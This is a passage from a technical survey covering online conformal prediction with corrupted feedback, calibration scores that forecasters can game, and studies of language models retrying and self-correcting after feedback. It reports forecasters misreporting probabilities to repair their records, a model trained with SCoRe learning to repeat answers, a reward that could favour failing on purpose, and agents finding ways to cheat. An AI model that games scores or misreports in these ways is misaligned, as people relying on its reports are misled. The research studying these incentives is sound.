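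Cao and Bansal instead compare the observations the model predicted with what the robot's cameras then show. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a margin of uncertainty, and the filter acts on the worst case within that margin. In the slippery area the error rose immediately, and the car steered away in time. They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded movements that had succeeded or failed before. When the camera images were out of date, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

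The case for the method rests on these experiments, because the formal guarantee for the real robot is much weaker than their results. With the settings for the arm, it gives at least a 75% chance that the model's error exceeds the margin on no more than 45% of steps, plus 17/T for the starting period. Even this assumes that new movements are exchangeable with those used to calibrate the filter, which may not hold once the filter intervenes.

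### Hitting the target with useless sets

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, raise a more basic objection to guarantees about average coverage. Without looking at the data, a program can return the set of all possible answers on 90% of rounds and the empty set on the other 10%. Its miscoverage is then exactly 10%, even though its sets contain no information.

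Adaptive conformal inference does nearly the same thing if the step size is too large. Suppose γ = 10 and the level starts at 0.1. A hit raises the level to 1.1, so the next set is empty and misses. The miss lowers the level to −7.9, and the next eight sets contain everything. The program makes only one real prediction every ten rounds, yet it misses exactly once in each cycle. The guarantee also looks better, because its bound falls from 181/T to 1.09/T.

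Bastani and colleagues respond with a stricter requirement, threshold-calibrated coverage. A threshold is the largest error a set allows for, such as 14 loaves on either side of the forecast. Miscoverage must be close to 10% among the rounds that used each threshold, not just overall. The trick then fails, because the full sets never miss and the empty sets always do. Their algorithm, MVP, keeps a separate record for each range of thresholds. It can also do this for groups of cases, so the bakery could require 90% coverage on weekends as well as on weekdays. For each combination of group and threshold range, the gap from the target shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds in it. Ramalingam and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, threshold-calibrated coverage is equivalent to low regret separately on the rounds that used each threshold.

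MVP gives a stricter guarantee but adapts more slowly. When Gibbs and Candès ran a version of MVP without groups on the stock data, it adapted little to changes in the market and often did about as well as a fixed level. MVP relies on the whole history of each threshold, so a threshold that worked well for years can remain in use after conditions change.

Gibbs and Candès also tested whether DtACI learns the right level or only reacts to its past misses. If it only reacted, it would swing between sets that are too wide and sets that are too narrow, and the errors would cancel out. Coverage would be above 90% when the level was low and below 90% when it was high. When they grouped the rounds of the stock test by level, coverage was almost exactly 90% in most groups. In simulations where they knew the correct level, DtACI also followed it closely as it changed.

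This is good evidence that DtACI's sets were informative in those tests, but they may not be informative on other data. The error bars around the group results aren't guaranteed to be accurate either, because the market was changing. The same check works for any system that records both its levels and its misses, and it would immediately expose the full-and-empty trick.

### When the record hides misses

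All these methods need feedback on whether their sets contained the answer, which real systems do not always get. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lists methods that keep a coverage guarantee when hit-or-miss feedback arrives only on some rounds, and adds one that receives the true answer on randomly chosen rounds. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a program that receives the true answer only after a hit. A plant-identification app would get this kind of feedback if users picked the right species from its shortlist or clicked "none of these". Returning every species would guarantee a hit, so the method is also designed to keep the sets small.

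False feedback that records misses as hits makes the miss rate look lower than it is. Reports that go missing at random don't cause this problem, because hits and misses are equally affected. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies how a rule that adjusts a threshold after each reported hit or miss behaves when some of the reports are corrupted.

The effect of hidden misses on adaptive conformal inference can be worked out from its update rule. The following is a derivation, not a published result. Suppose that each miss has a probability ε of entering the record as a hit, independently of everything else, and that the record is otherwise correct. If the true miscoverage is m, the recorded miscoverage is (1 − ε) × m. The rule responds only to the record, so it moves the recorded miscoverage to the target:

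(1 − ε) × m = α, so m = α / (1 − ε)

This holds only if the level does not drift away. Below 0, the set is full and always hits, and the hit is recorded, so the level rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, but each miss is recorded only with probability 1 − ε. The level still tends to come back down if 1 − ε is greater than α, which for a 10% target means the record omits fewer than 90% of misses. If it omits more, the level keeps rising and the sets stay empty.

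| Share of misses hidden | Recorded miscoverage | True miscoverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the record omits every miss, each round raises the level by 0.0005 at the usual step size. From a starting level of 0.1, the sets shrink to nothing after about 1,800 rounds. A recorded miss rate of zero could at least alert someone to the fault. If the record omits half of the misses, the recorded rate is exactly on target, so there is no such warning.

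The bakery could easily have this problem if it bakes just enough loaves to reach the top of the predicted range and its software records sales as demand. If the range ends at 114 and customers want 130, the bakery sells out and the software records 114, which counts as a hit. The record therefore includes only the misses where demand fell below the range. The rule brings these to 10% of days, so if demand is above the range as often as below it, the true miss rate is 20%.

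False alarms have the opposite effect. If a share δ of hits is recorded as misses, true miscoverage is (α − δ)/(1 − δ) by the same reasoning. With a 10% target and 5% of hits misrecorded, true miscoverage falls to about 5.3%, and the sets are wider than they need to be. If more than 10% of hits are misrecorded, even a full set produces too many recorded misses, so the level keeps falling and every set eventually contains all possible answers.

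## Forecasters who misreport to repair their record

Unlike the learning rules and prediction sets described so far, which only use an error record, a forecaster with a published score benefits from a record that looks good. Under some standard scores, it can expect a better score by announcing a probability it knows to be wrong, often because it has seen past outcomes.

The scores in question measure calibration, and the most common is the expected calibration error (ECE):

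ECE = Σ (n_p / T) × |f_p − p|

Here T is the number of rounds, n_p is the number of rounds with forecast p, and f_p is the share of those rounds in which the event happened. The sum runs over every forecast value used. In the earlier weather example, the 70% forecasts have a shortfall of 2, because it rained on 12 of the 20 days instead of 14. The ECE is the sum of all such surpluses and shortfalls, ignoring their signs, divided by T.

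Forecasts can have a low ECE without being informative. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated but never indicates which days will be rainy. The program that alternates between full and empty prediction sets is similarly unhelpful.

### Calibration without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in a 1998 paper that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about the process behind them. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals kept rejecting the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it appeared seven years after the first technical report.

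No forecasting rule without randomness can guarantee that its forecasts will match the observed frequencies. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits the argument to Oakes. Suppose it rains whenever the rule's forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 points away from the frequency of rain on the days it was given. Foster and Vohra's forecaster chooses partly at random, so even an opponent who knows the method cannot predict the exact forecast.

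Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who picks each day's weather after seeing all past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, and therefore each day's chance of rain. It can then announce that chance, rounded to one of N values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the ECE, and random variation in the weather over T days adds at most ½√(N/T) on average. With 10 values and 1,000 days, each adds at most 0.05, so the expected ECE is at most 0.1.

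The forecaster does not know the rainmaker's strategy, but the minimax theorem implies that it does not need to. In a finite game with randomised strategies, if a player can achieve a certain result by replying to each strategy the opponent might use, it also has a single strategy that achieves at least as good a result against all of them. The forecaster can therefore guarantee the same 0.1 using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes. N³ days are enough for an expected ECE of 1/N, so a million days are enough to reach 0.01.

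Hart's proof does not construct the strategy. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, show more clearly how the record helps. In the first stage of their argument, the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain and, for each forecast value, keeps a running total of how far the true chances were above or below it. Suppose the chance of rain has tended to be above 70% on days with a 70% forecast, and today's chance is 65%. The forecaster announces 70% anyway, because this brings the total for 70% closer to zero, a step they call bias removal. The minimax theorem then extends the guarantee to a forecaster who does not know the chances. Their bound on the total error over T rounds grows as about T^0.663, the first explicit exponent below the 2/3 in Foster and Vohra's bound.

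In bias removal, a forecaster deliberately misreports to secure a guarantee against the worst possible opponent. A forecaster who faces ordinary events can misreport in the same way to improve its score.

### Ten false reports

This example adds numbers to one from Gokul and colleagues. There are 300 rounds: 100 flips of a fair coin, then 100 outcomes that are certain to be 0, then 100 that are certain to be 1. The forecaster knows all this in advance, but not how the coin will land. Of the 100 flips, 55 land on 1.

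An honest forecaster reports 1/2 for the flips, then 0, then 1. A strategic forecaster also reports 1/2 for the flips, but then sees that it has a surplus of 5 ones at that value, so it reports 1/2 for ten of the certain zeros as well.

| Report | Honest: rounds | Honest: ones | Honest: gap | Strategic: rounds | Strategic: ones | Strategic: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
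| 1/2 | 100 | 55 | 5 | 110 | 55 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| ECE | | | 5/300 = 0.0167 | | | 0 |

Each false report of 1/2 adds 0.5 to the expected number of 1s and nothing to the actual number, so ten of them cancel the surplus of five. If the coin had landed on 1 only 45 times, the forecaster could instead have reported 1/2 on ten rounds where the outcome was certain to be 1. By misreporting this way, it can always reach an ECE of 0.

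The forecaster's readers are worse off, because ten times they hear that an outcome is a toss-up when the forecaster knows it is not. The total squared loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between report and outcome, rises from 25 to 27.5.

The honest forecaster's ECE averages about 0.013 over all the ways the coin could land, and four times as many rounds would halve it. But the advantage of lying can be much larger. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) consider coins that all have slightly different probabilities. An honest forecaster then uses each value, such as 50.3%, only once. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so it differs from the forecast by about 0.5, and with 100 of these coins among the 300 rounds the ECE is about 0.17. More rounds do not help, since each new coin has a new value. A forecaster who calls every coin 50% and repairs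 its record in the certain rounds still gets an ECE of 0.

The trick also works when outcomes are uncertain. Smooth calibration error is a variant of the ECE that treats nearby forecasts as similar, so a surplus of ones at 50% can largely cancel a shortfall at 51%. Suppose a forecaster says 50% for the first 5,000 of 10,000 fair coin flips, and 2,550 of them produce ones, a surplus of 50. If it then says slightly more than 51% for the rest, those flips will tend to fall short of the forecast and cancel the surplus. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a strategy of this kind works for any independent events whose probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. Over T events, the honest forecaster's total error grows with √T, while the strategic forecaster's grows only as a power of log T.

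### Truthful scores and what they give up

A score is truthful if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the true probabilities. A score that gives everybody zero is truthful but useless, so Haghtalab and colleagues add two requirements. A score is complete if the penalty per round for correct forecasts shrinks to zero, and sound if the penalty per round for systematically wrong forecasts does not.

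All the scores below are sound. For each score with a truthfulness gap, the table gives the total penalties over T rounds in an example that shows the gap.

| Score | Complete? | Honest reports compared with the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Yes | Honest penalty grows with T, strategic penalty is 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes | Honest penalty grows with √T, strategic penalty is 0 |
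| U-calibration error | Yes | Honest penalty grows with √T, strategic penalty stays below a constant |
| Proper scoring rules | No | No strategy beats honest reports |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes | Honest penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible |

Proper scoring rules are scores that reward honesty in every single round. Squared loss is the best-known example. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports r, then

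expected squared loss = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only for an honest report, and the second does not depend on the report. Each round has its own loss, so no later report can repair an earlier one.

Squared loss fails completeness because of the second term. A forecaster who correctly reports 1/2 for a fair coin loses 0.25 every round. A forecaster who reports 30% for events with a 10% chance averages a loss of only 0.13, although its reports are wrong. The score therefore mixes forecast error with the unpredictability of the events. This does not matter when two forecasters face the same events, because the second term is the same for both. But a reader cannot tell from a squared loss of 0.25 whether to take a 70% forecast at face value, which is what a calibration score is for.

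Haghtalab and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps completeness. Their score is the smooth calibration error of a random selection of rounds, each included with probability one half, averaged over all possible selections. The forecaster cannot know which of its past errors will count, so it cannot cancel them exactly.

In a random half of the rounds in the 300-round example, the honest forecaster's average gap is about 2.9, down from a surplus of 5 over all the rounds. The strategic forecaster's average gap is about 2.1, up from zero, because a random half rarely contains equal numbers of ones and zeros. Misreporting still helps, but its advantage falls from 5 to 0.8. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the penalty for honest forecasting is never more than a constant multiple of the lowest possible penalty, but their theorem doesn't specify the constant.

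### An incentive to hedge

Subsampling does not help when a false report benefits the forecaster regardless of their record. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found such a case in U-calibration error, which measures how much worse off people could be by acting on the forecasts than by making the same choice every day.

Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on 100 days and 80% on another 100, and it happens to rain on 23 of the first 100 and 80 of the second. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 21% leaves it at home on the first 100 days. Because it rained on 23 of those days, they would have done slightly better by always carrying one. This shortfall, called regret, adds to the honest forecaster's penalty.

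If the forecaster instead announces 40% and 60%, the same person carries an umbrella every day and has no regret by this measure. People who only carry one when the chance is above 50% still do so on the right days. The penalty falls to zero, but anyone with a threshold between 20% and 40% loses useful information. The score doesn't count this loss because it only compares people's results with those of a fixed choice. A random half of the days would show the same pattern, so subsampling doesn't remove the incentive.

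Qiao and Zhao's remedy, step calibration error, also penalises forecasts that are too cautious. For each cut-off, it sums outcome minus forecast over all forecasts at or below that cut-off, then takes the largest absolute total. The honest forecaster's penalty is 23 − 20 = 3. The hedging forecaster expected 40 rainy days among the first 100 and got 23, so its penalty is 17.

Adding subsampling brings honest reports within a constant factor of the best possible score when events are independent. The guarantee is nearly as good for dependent events if their probabilities contain some random noise. Qiao and Zhao prove that, without such noise, no complete score can both protect everyone who acts on the forecasts and be close to truthful. In their counterexample, an honest forecaster's penalty grows with T, while a strategic forecaster's grows only with √T.

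### With and without feedback

Like the doctor graded on one batch of estimates, a forecaster who sees no outcomes between reports may still have a reason to misreport. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* shows that replacing every report with the average report never raises the ECE and often lowers it. This is because values that appear only once almost always look wrong, which is also why the slightly different coins scored so badly.

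A better score solves the problem completely in this setting. The paper's score uses a random cut-off between 0 and 1 to split the reports into those below it and those above it. It sums report minus outcome within each group and adds the squares of the two sums, then averages the result over all cut-offs and divides by T². The expected score equals the score the reports would get against the true probabilities, plus an amount that no report can change. Honest reports make the first part zero. The score is also complete and sound.

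Feedback between reports breaks this guarantee. In the 300-round example, honest reports score 25/300², or about 0.0003, and the ten false reports lower the score to 0. A forecaster without feedback could not have done this, because it would not have known whether the coin had produced too many ones or too many zeros.

Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that no complete and sound score is exactly truthful if the forecaster sees each outcome before making its next report, even when the events are independent.

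They begin with a simple case in which the order of the rounds does not affect the score. Suppose there are ten fair coin flips, followed by ten outcomes that are certain to be 1. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten flips come up 0. If that happens, an honest forecaster has ten reports of 1/2 that all ended in 0, followed by ten correct reports of 1. Its record looks badly calibrated, although it did nothing wrong. If it instead keeps reporting 1/2 during the certain rounds, it ends with twenty reports of 1/2, ten zeros and ten ones, which looks perfectly calibrated.

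With enough rounds, a complete and sound score must give the perfect-looking record the lower penalty. Therefore, a forecaster who lies only after this rare run of zeros has a lower expected penalty than one who is always honest.

For scores that do depend on order, the proof compares two kinds of sequence. In the calibrated kind, every report is 1/2 and every outcome is a fair coin flip. The miscalibrated kind is the same except that the report is 1 whenever the outcome is 1, so every report of 1/2 is followed by an outcome of 0. A complete and sound score must give the miscalibrated kind a higher average penalty once the sequences are long enough.

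If we turn the first kind into the second one round at a time, the average penalty must rise at some round. The only change in that round is that the report for an outcome of 1 goes from 1/2 to 1. So after some history, reporting 1/2 scores better than reporting 1, even though the next outcome is certain to be 1. Gokul and colleagues then construct a series of independent events in which that history can occur.

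They also show that if every event has a 75% chance, an exactly truthful score must give an honest forecaster at least a third of the penalty it gives one who always reports 50%. Squared loss easily satisfies this, with penalties of 0.1875 and 0.25 per round. A complete and sound score cannot, because the honest forecaster's penalty per round must shrink to zero over time while the other forecaster's does not.

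### How small the remaining gain can be

The impossibility result depends on rare histories, so it guarantees only a tiny gain. For 100 rounds, the fair-coin argument guarantees about 3 × 10⁻³² times the difference in average penalty between the two kinds of sequence. Using biased coins, Gokul and colleagues show that the largest possible gain cannot shrink at any fixed exponential rate, so in the long run it exceeds even a quantity that halves every thousand rounds.

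They also construct scores that come close to this limit. The first step is to forgive small errors:

score = max(0, calibration error − τ)

The allowance τ covers ordinary bad luck, so an honest forecaster almost always scores 0. For one measure of calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts as similar, the paper's bound on the honest forecaster's expected score is ¼ × e^(−Tτ²/8), provided that Tτ² is at least 32. With 10,000 rounds and an allowance of 0.1, this is less than one millionth. No strategy can score below 0, so none can improve on honest forecasting by more than that. A million rounds would give the same bound with an allowance of 0.01.

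This removes nearly all of the reward for lying but does not penalize small lies. With an allowance of 0.05, both forecasters in the 300-round example would score 0. The second step therefore adds a small multiple of the average squared loss. With a multiple of 0.1, the honest forecaster scores 0.0083 and the strategic one 0.0092.

With 10,000 rounds, an allowance of 0.1 and the same multiple, the honest forecaster's expected score is within about 0.004% of the lowest any strategy could achieve. The score stays complete because the allowance and the multiple both shrink toward zero as the number of rounds grows. Over a short run, though, the allowance has to be large to cover bad luck, so it will also mask real miscalibration.

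### What the proofs assume

These results on misreporting assume that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. A real forecaster can be wrong about them, so it can make its record worse by trying to repair it. For example, it might already have a surplus of ones among the outcomes it forecast at 1/2. If it then reports 1/2 for an outcome it believes is certain to be zero, and the outcome is one, the surplus grows by half a point.

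The proofs also assume that the forecaster tries to minimise its score. They show which reports earn the best score, but not whether a system trained on that score would learn to make them.

The positive results also require the outcomes to be independent of the forecasts. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with a counterexample they call highly contrived. The first outcome is a fair coin flip. If the forecaster's first report is 0, every later outcome is 0. Otherwise, every later outcome is another fair coin flip. If the forecaster honestly reports 1/2 each time, the penalty under their subsampled score keeps growing, whereas always reporting 0 keeps it below a constant.

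Squared loss also fails here. Over 1,000 rounds, the honest forecaster's total loss is 250, while a forecaster who always reports 0 has an expected total loss of only 0.5. This is an extreme form of the steering that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe.

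## Language models that retry after feedback on a failed attempt

A forecaster's record consists of probabilities and outcomes. A language model can also read a written account of what went wrong, and many agents have one in their context when they retry a failed task.

### The retry loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described an early version of the loop:

1. The agent attempts the task.
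2. An evaluator produces the error signal, such as a failed test or a verdict of "wrong".
3. A language model reads the attempt and the error signal, and writes a short reflection on what to do differently.
4. The agent starts again with the reflection in its context. In programming tasks, the context also includes the previous program and its test results.

The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. The agent keeps only the last one to three reflections so that they fit in the model's context window.

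In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent slightly misdiagnosed the failure, blaming it on looking for the mug first when the real mistake was leaving desk 1, but it also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. Using that fact, it went straight to desk 1 on the second attempt, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

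### Results from 2023

The first results are dated because they come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shinn and colleagues' agent, which wrote reflections after failed attempts, solved 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 attempts. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without writing reflections. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91%.

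The programming agent could not see the official tests, so it wrote up to six of its own. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding reflections without tests lowered this to 52%, because the agent could not tell when its program already worked and made harmful edits. Adding tests without reflections left it at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. The results also depended on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. With both tests and reflections, the agent solved 77% of the MBPP problems, below the 80% that GPT-4 solved alone.

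In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had the same model write an answer, then criticise and rewrite it up to four times, without an outside evaluator. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, such as improving a reply in a conversation or making code run faster. In mathematics, the gain was at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its answers was that everything looked good.

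*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested what happens when a model isn't told whether its answer is right. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

| | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Up to two retries, stopping at a correct answer | 84.3% | 89.7% |
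| Two retries without outside information | 74.7% | 41.8% |

In the second row, the experimenters used the answer key to stop the retries as soon as the model was right, so accuracy could not fall. Without the key, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 95.5% to 89.0%.

Huang and colleagues also found that the feedback in one Self-Refine task had mostly supplied instructions that the original prompt lacked. The task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and self-correction had raised the score from 44 to 67. When they wrote a clearer initial prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

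### Feedback, extra attempts and selection

A retry loop can do better than a single attempt because the feedback contains useful information, because the model gets more attempts, or because something selects the best one. The CommonSenseQA result shows how easily these can be confused. Each question has five options. If the model had responded to each "wrong" by picking at random among the options it had not yet tried, two retries would have fixed half of its errors and raised its accuracy to 87.9%, almost the 89.7% that Huang and colleagues measured. Nearly all of the measured gain could have come from extra guesses checked against an answer key.

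Extra attempts help little unless the system can select among them. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, at least one of five tries will be right 83% of the time. A reliable test can find that one, but a system that returns the last try still succeeds only 30% of the time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) defines retrying to cover both cases. When a test is available, the system returns an attempt that passed it, and otherwise it returns the final attempt. A system without a test can still select by majority voting, which returns the most common answer.

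To show that feedback itself helps, an experiment has to compare retrying after feedback with making the same number of independent attempts, and choose the final answer equally well in both cases.

### Learning from scores alone

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) removed the written reflection. They show the model its earlier attempts, each with a numerical score, and ask it to try again. This is a form of in-context reinforcement learning, which does not change the model's weights.

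One task was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After each step, GPT-4.1 scored its own work by judging whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the environment provided the scores. In a third task, the model received the title of a paper published after its training ended and had to reproduce the abstract, with the score based on overlap with the real one.

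| Task | Scores in context | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, share solved | 90% | 47% | 44% | 49% |
| ScienceWorld, out of 100 | 88 | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| Unseen abstracts, overlap | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The Game of 24 figures count a puzzle as solved if any of 50 attempts was right, so selection does not explain the difference. Extra attempts do not explain it either. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the puzzles in a single attempt. If it had a 6% chance on every puzzle, it would have solved about 95% of them in 50 independent attempts, but it solved only 49%. The model must have had almost no chance on many of the puzzles without the scores.

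The abstracts are the clearest case of learning from a score, because the model could not have memorised them. With only 200 scored attempts, it did better than the best of 1,024 independent ones. Such learning depends on what the score measures. A later section covers agents that used feedback to find ways to cheat.

Song and colleagues also tried setting all the scores to zero and, separately, keeping only the last three attempts. Both changes lowered performance. The method did not always score highest. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B scored 80.0% with the method and 83.3% with Self-Refine, a difference of one question in 30.

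### Whether failed attempts help

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, found that models learned best when the record left out their failures. In one task, a model sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories. After each message, it learned whether its choice was correct, but it never saw the right category after a mistake.

The models learned effectively when the context held only their past successes, but not when it held all the past messages with the models' choices and the verdicts on them. The most stable version put a random tenth of the past successes in the context for each new message. With this version, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Adding failures slowed learning but did not stop it. Removing or reversing the verdicts left almost no improvement, so the gain did not come merely from seeing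 more messages.

The two studies differ in how much a model can learn from a failure. In Monea and colleagues' study, learning that an answer is wrong rules out one of 77 categories, while learning that it is correct identifies the right category and gives the model an example to copy. Song and colleagues' models retried the same problem, with scores that showed which attempts, or even which steps, had come closest. Monea and colleagues also had their models answer without reasoning first, and they suggest that models might use mistakes better if they reasoned about them explicitly.

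### The self-correction blind spot

Even a model that knows the right answer may not correct an error in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two places. In one condition, a user's message contained the error. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue. For example, the text might state that 1 + 1 is 3. The blind spot is the share of the model's accuracy that disappears when the error is in its own reply:

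blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. With a blind spot that large, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would reach it only 28% of the time after its own. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

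Tsui traces the problem to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answers contain 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without further training.

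The effect is much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known how to fix the rest. Presenting a failed attempt as someone else's work is easy to try, but it can't replace a test that shows the attempt is wrong.

### Training models to correct themselves

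If models rarely correct themselves because they have seen few corrections, one remedy is to train them on examples of corrections. Tsui did this with 5,306 examples and reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. But the errors in that test were put into the model's reply by someone else.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training models to correct inserted mistakes also teaches them to correct their own. They inserted mistakes into worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, and followed each mistake with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then trained three small models to produce the admission and the correction.

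The models learned to spot inserted mistakes but often missed real ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the real errors made by a model trained without inserted errors. Unrealistic examples don't obviously explain this gap, since on multiplication the program that generated mistakes could reproduce more than 95% of the models' real errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's errors depend on the context in which it makes them, and that training has to match that context as well as the errors. The models also often failed to fix errors they recognised. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of real errors but corrected only 40%, and it often wrote the same wrong step again.

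Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its own current mistakes. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SCoRe, in which the model answers a question, reads an instruction saying there might be an error, and answers again. During use, the model is never told whether its first answer was right.

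Simply rewarding correct second answers did not work. The model learned to give the best answer it could the first time and repeat it, which earns just as much reward on the training problems as real self-correction. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while penalising any change in how the model writes its first ones. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

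bonus = α × (second score − first score)

Here a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. With α = 2, the model gets a bonus of 2 for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty of 2 for changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

By this formula alone, a model would earn more in total by failing and then succeeding (0 + 1 + 2 = 3) than by succeeding twice (1 + 1 = 2). Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no sign of learning to fail on purpose, as its first-answer accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 52.6% to 60.0% with training. Answering a second time lowered its accuracy to 41.4% before training and raised it to 64.4% afterwards.

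Later methods also practise on real attempts but differ in how they prevent repetition. *PAG* (2025) has the model check its answer first and revise only if it judges the answer wrong, which removes the need for two stages. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model on maths problems that allow several attempts. A second attempt raised that model's accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%, compared with 42.3% to 43.2% for a model trained on single attempts.

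Models still sometimes repeat their first attempt instead of correcting it. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains models to write code that reproduces a chart. With one training method, the model repeated its first program in 63% of cases and gained almost nothing from a second try. A two-stage method similar to SCoRe's preserved its ability to correct itself. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes further variants, including SPOC, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model alternate between solving and checking.

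### Retries and independent attempts with equal compute

Every retry uses computing power that could have gone to a fresh attempt. Huang and colleagues compared a debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers, with majority voting among independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. Kumar and colleagues found that revision helped more for a model trained with SCoRe. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent ones raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 as first attempts and half as revisions of them raised it by 10.5.

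Without such training or good feedback, more recent reasoning models also did better with independent attempts than with sequential ones. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared equal numbers of solutions from each approach, using models including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap remained when both approaches used the same selection method. The extra text in sequential attempts did not explain it either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy almost unchanged.

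The more likely cause was that the models explored less. With earlier solutions in the context, they reasoned more briefly and gave answers that were more alike. Even error messages did not always help. After repeatedly failing the same test on one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth tries.

Better feedback can reverse the result. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recent models with three kinds of feedback: a bare pass or fail, the details of failed tests or grading criteria, and a critique by a language model. On a set of specialist reasoning tasks, independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts when given critiques. They plotted success against cost in dollars, which is a fairer comparison than counting attempts because a retry also has to process the earlier attempts.

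Some of this gain comes from information that is not available in an independent attempt. Models fixed far more of the failed requirements when their critics could see the grading criteria. This setup is realistic only when someone, such as a user, knows what is wrong with the draft.

A simple verdict can be enough feedback to help when the model makes many attempts. *ReAPO* (2026) compares independent attempts at AIME problems with pairs in which the second attempt follows a verdict on the first. Independent attempts were competitive when the budget was very small. At the largest budgets, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses.

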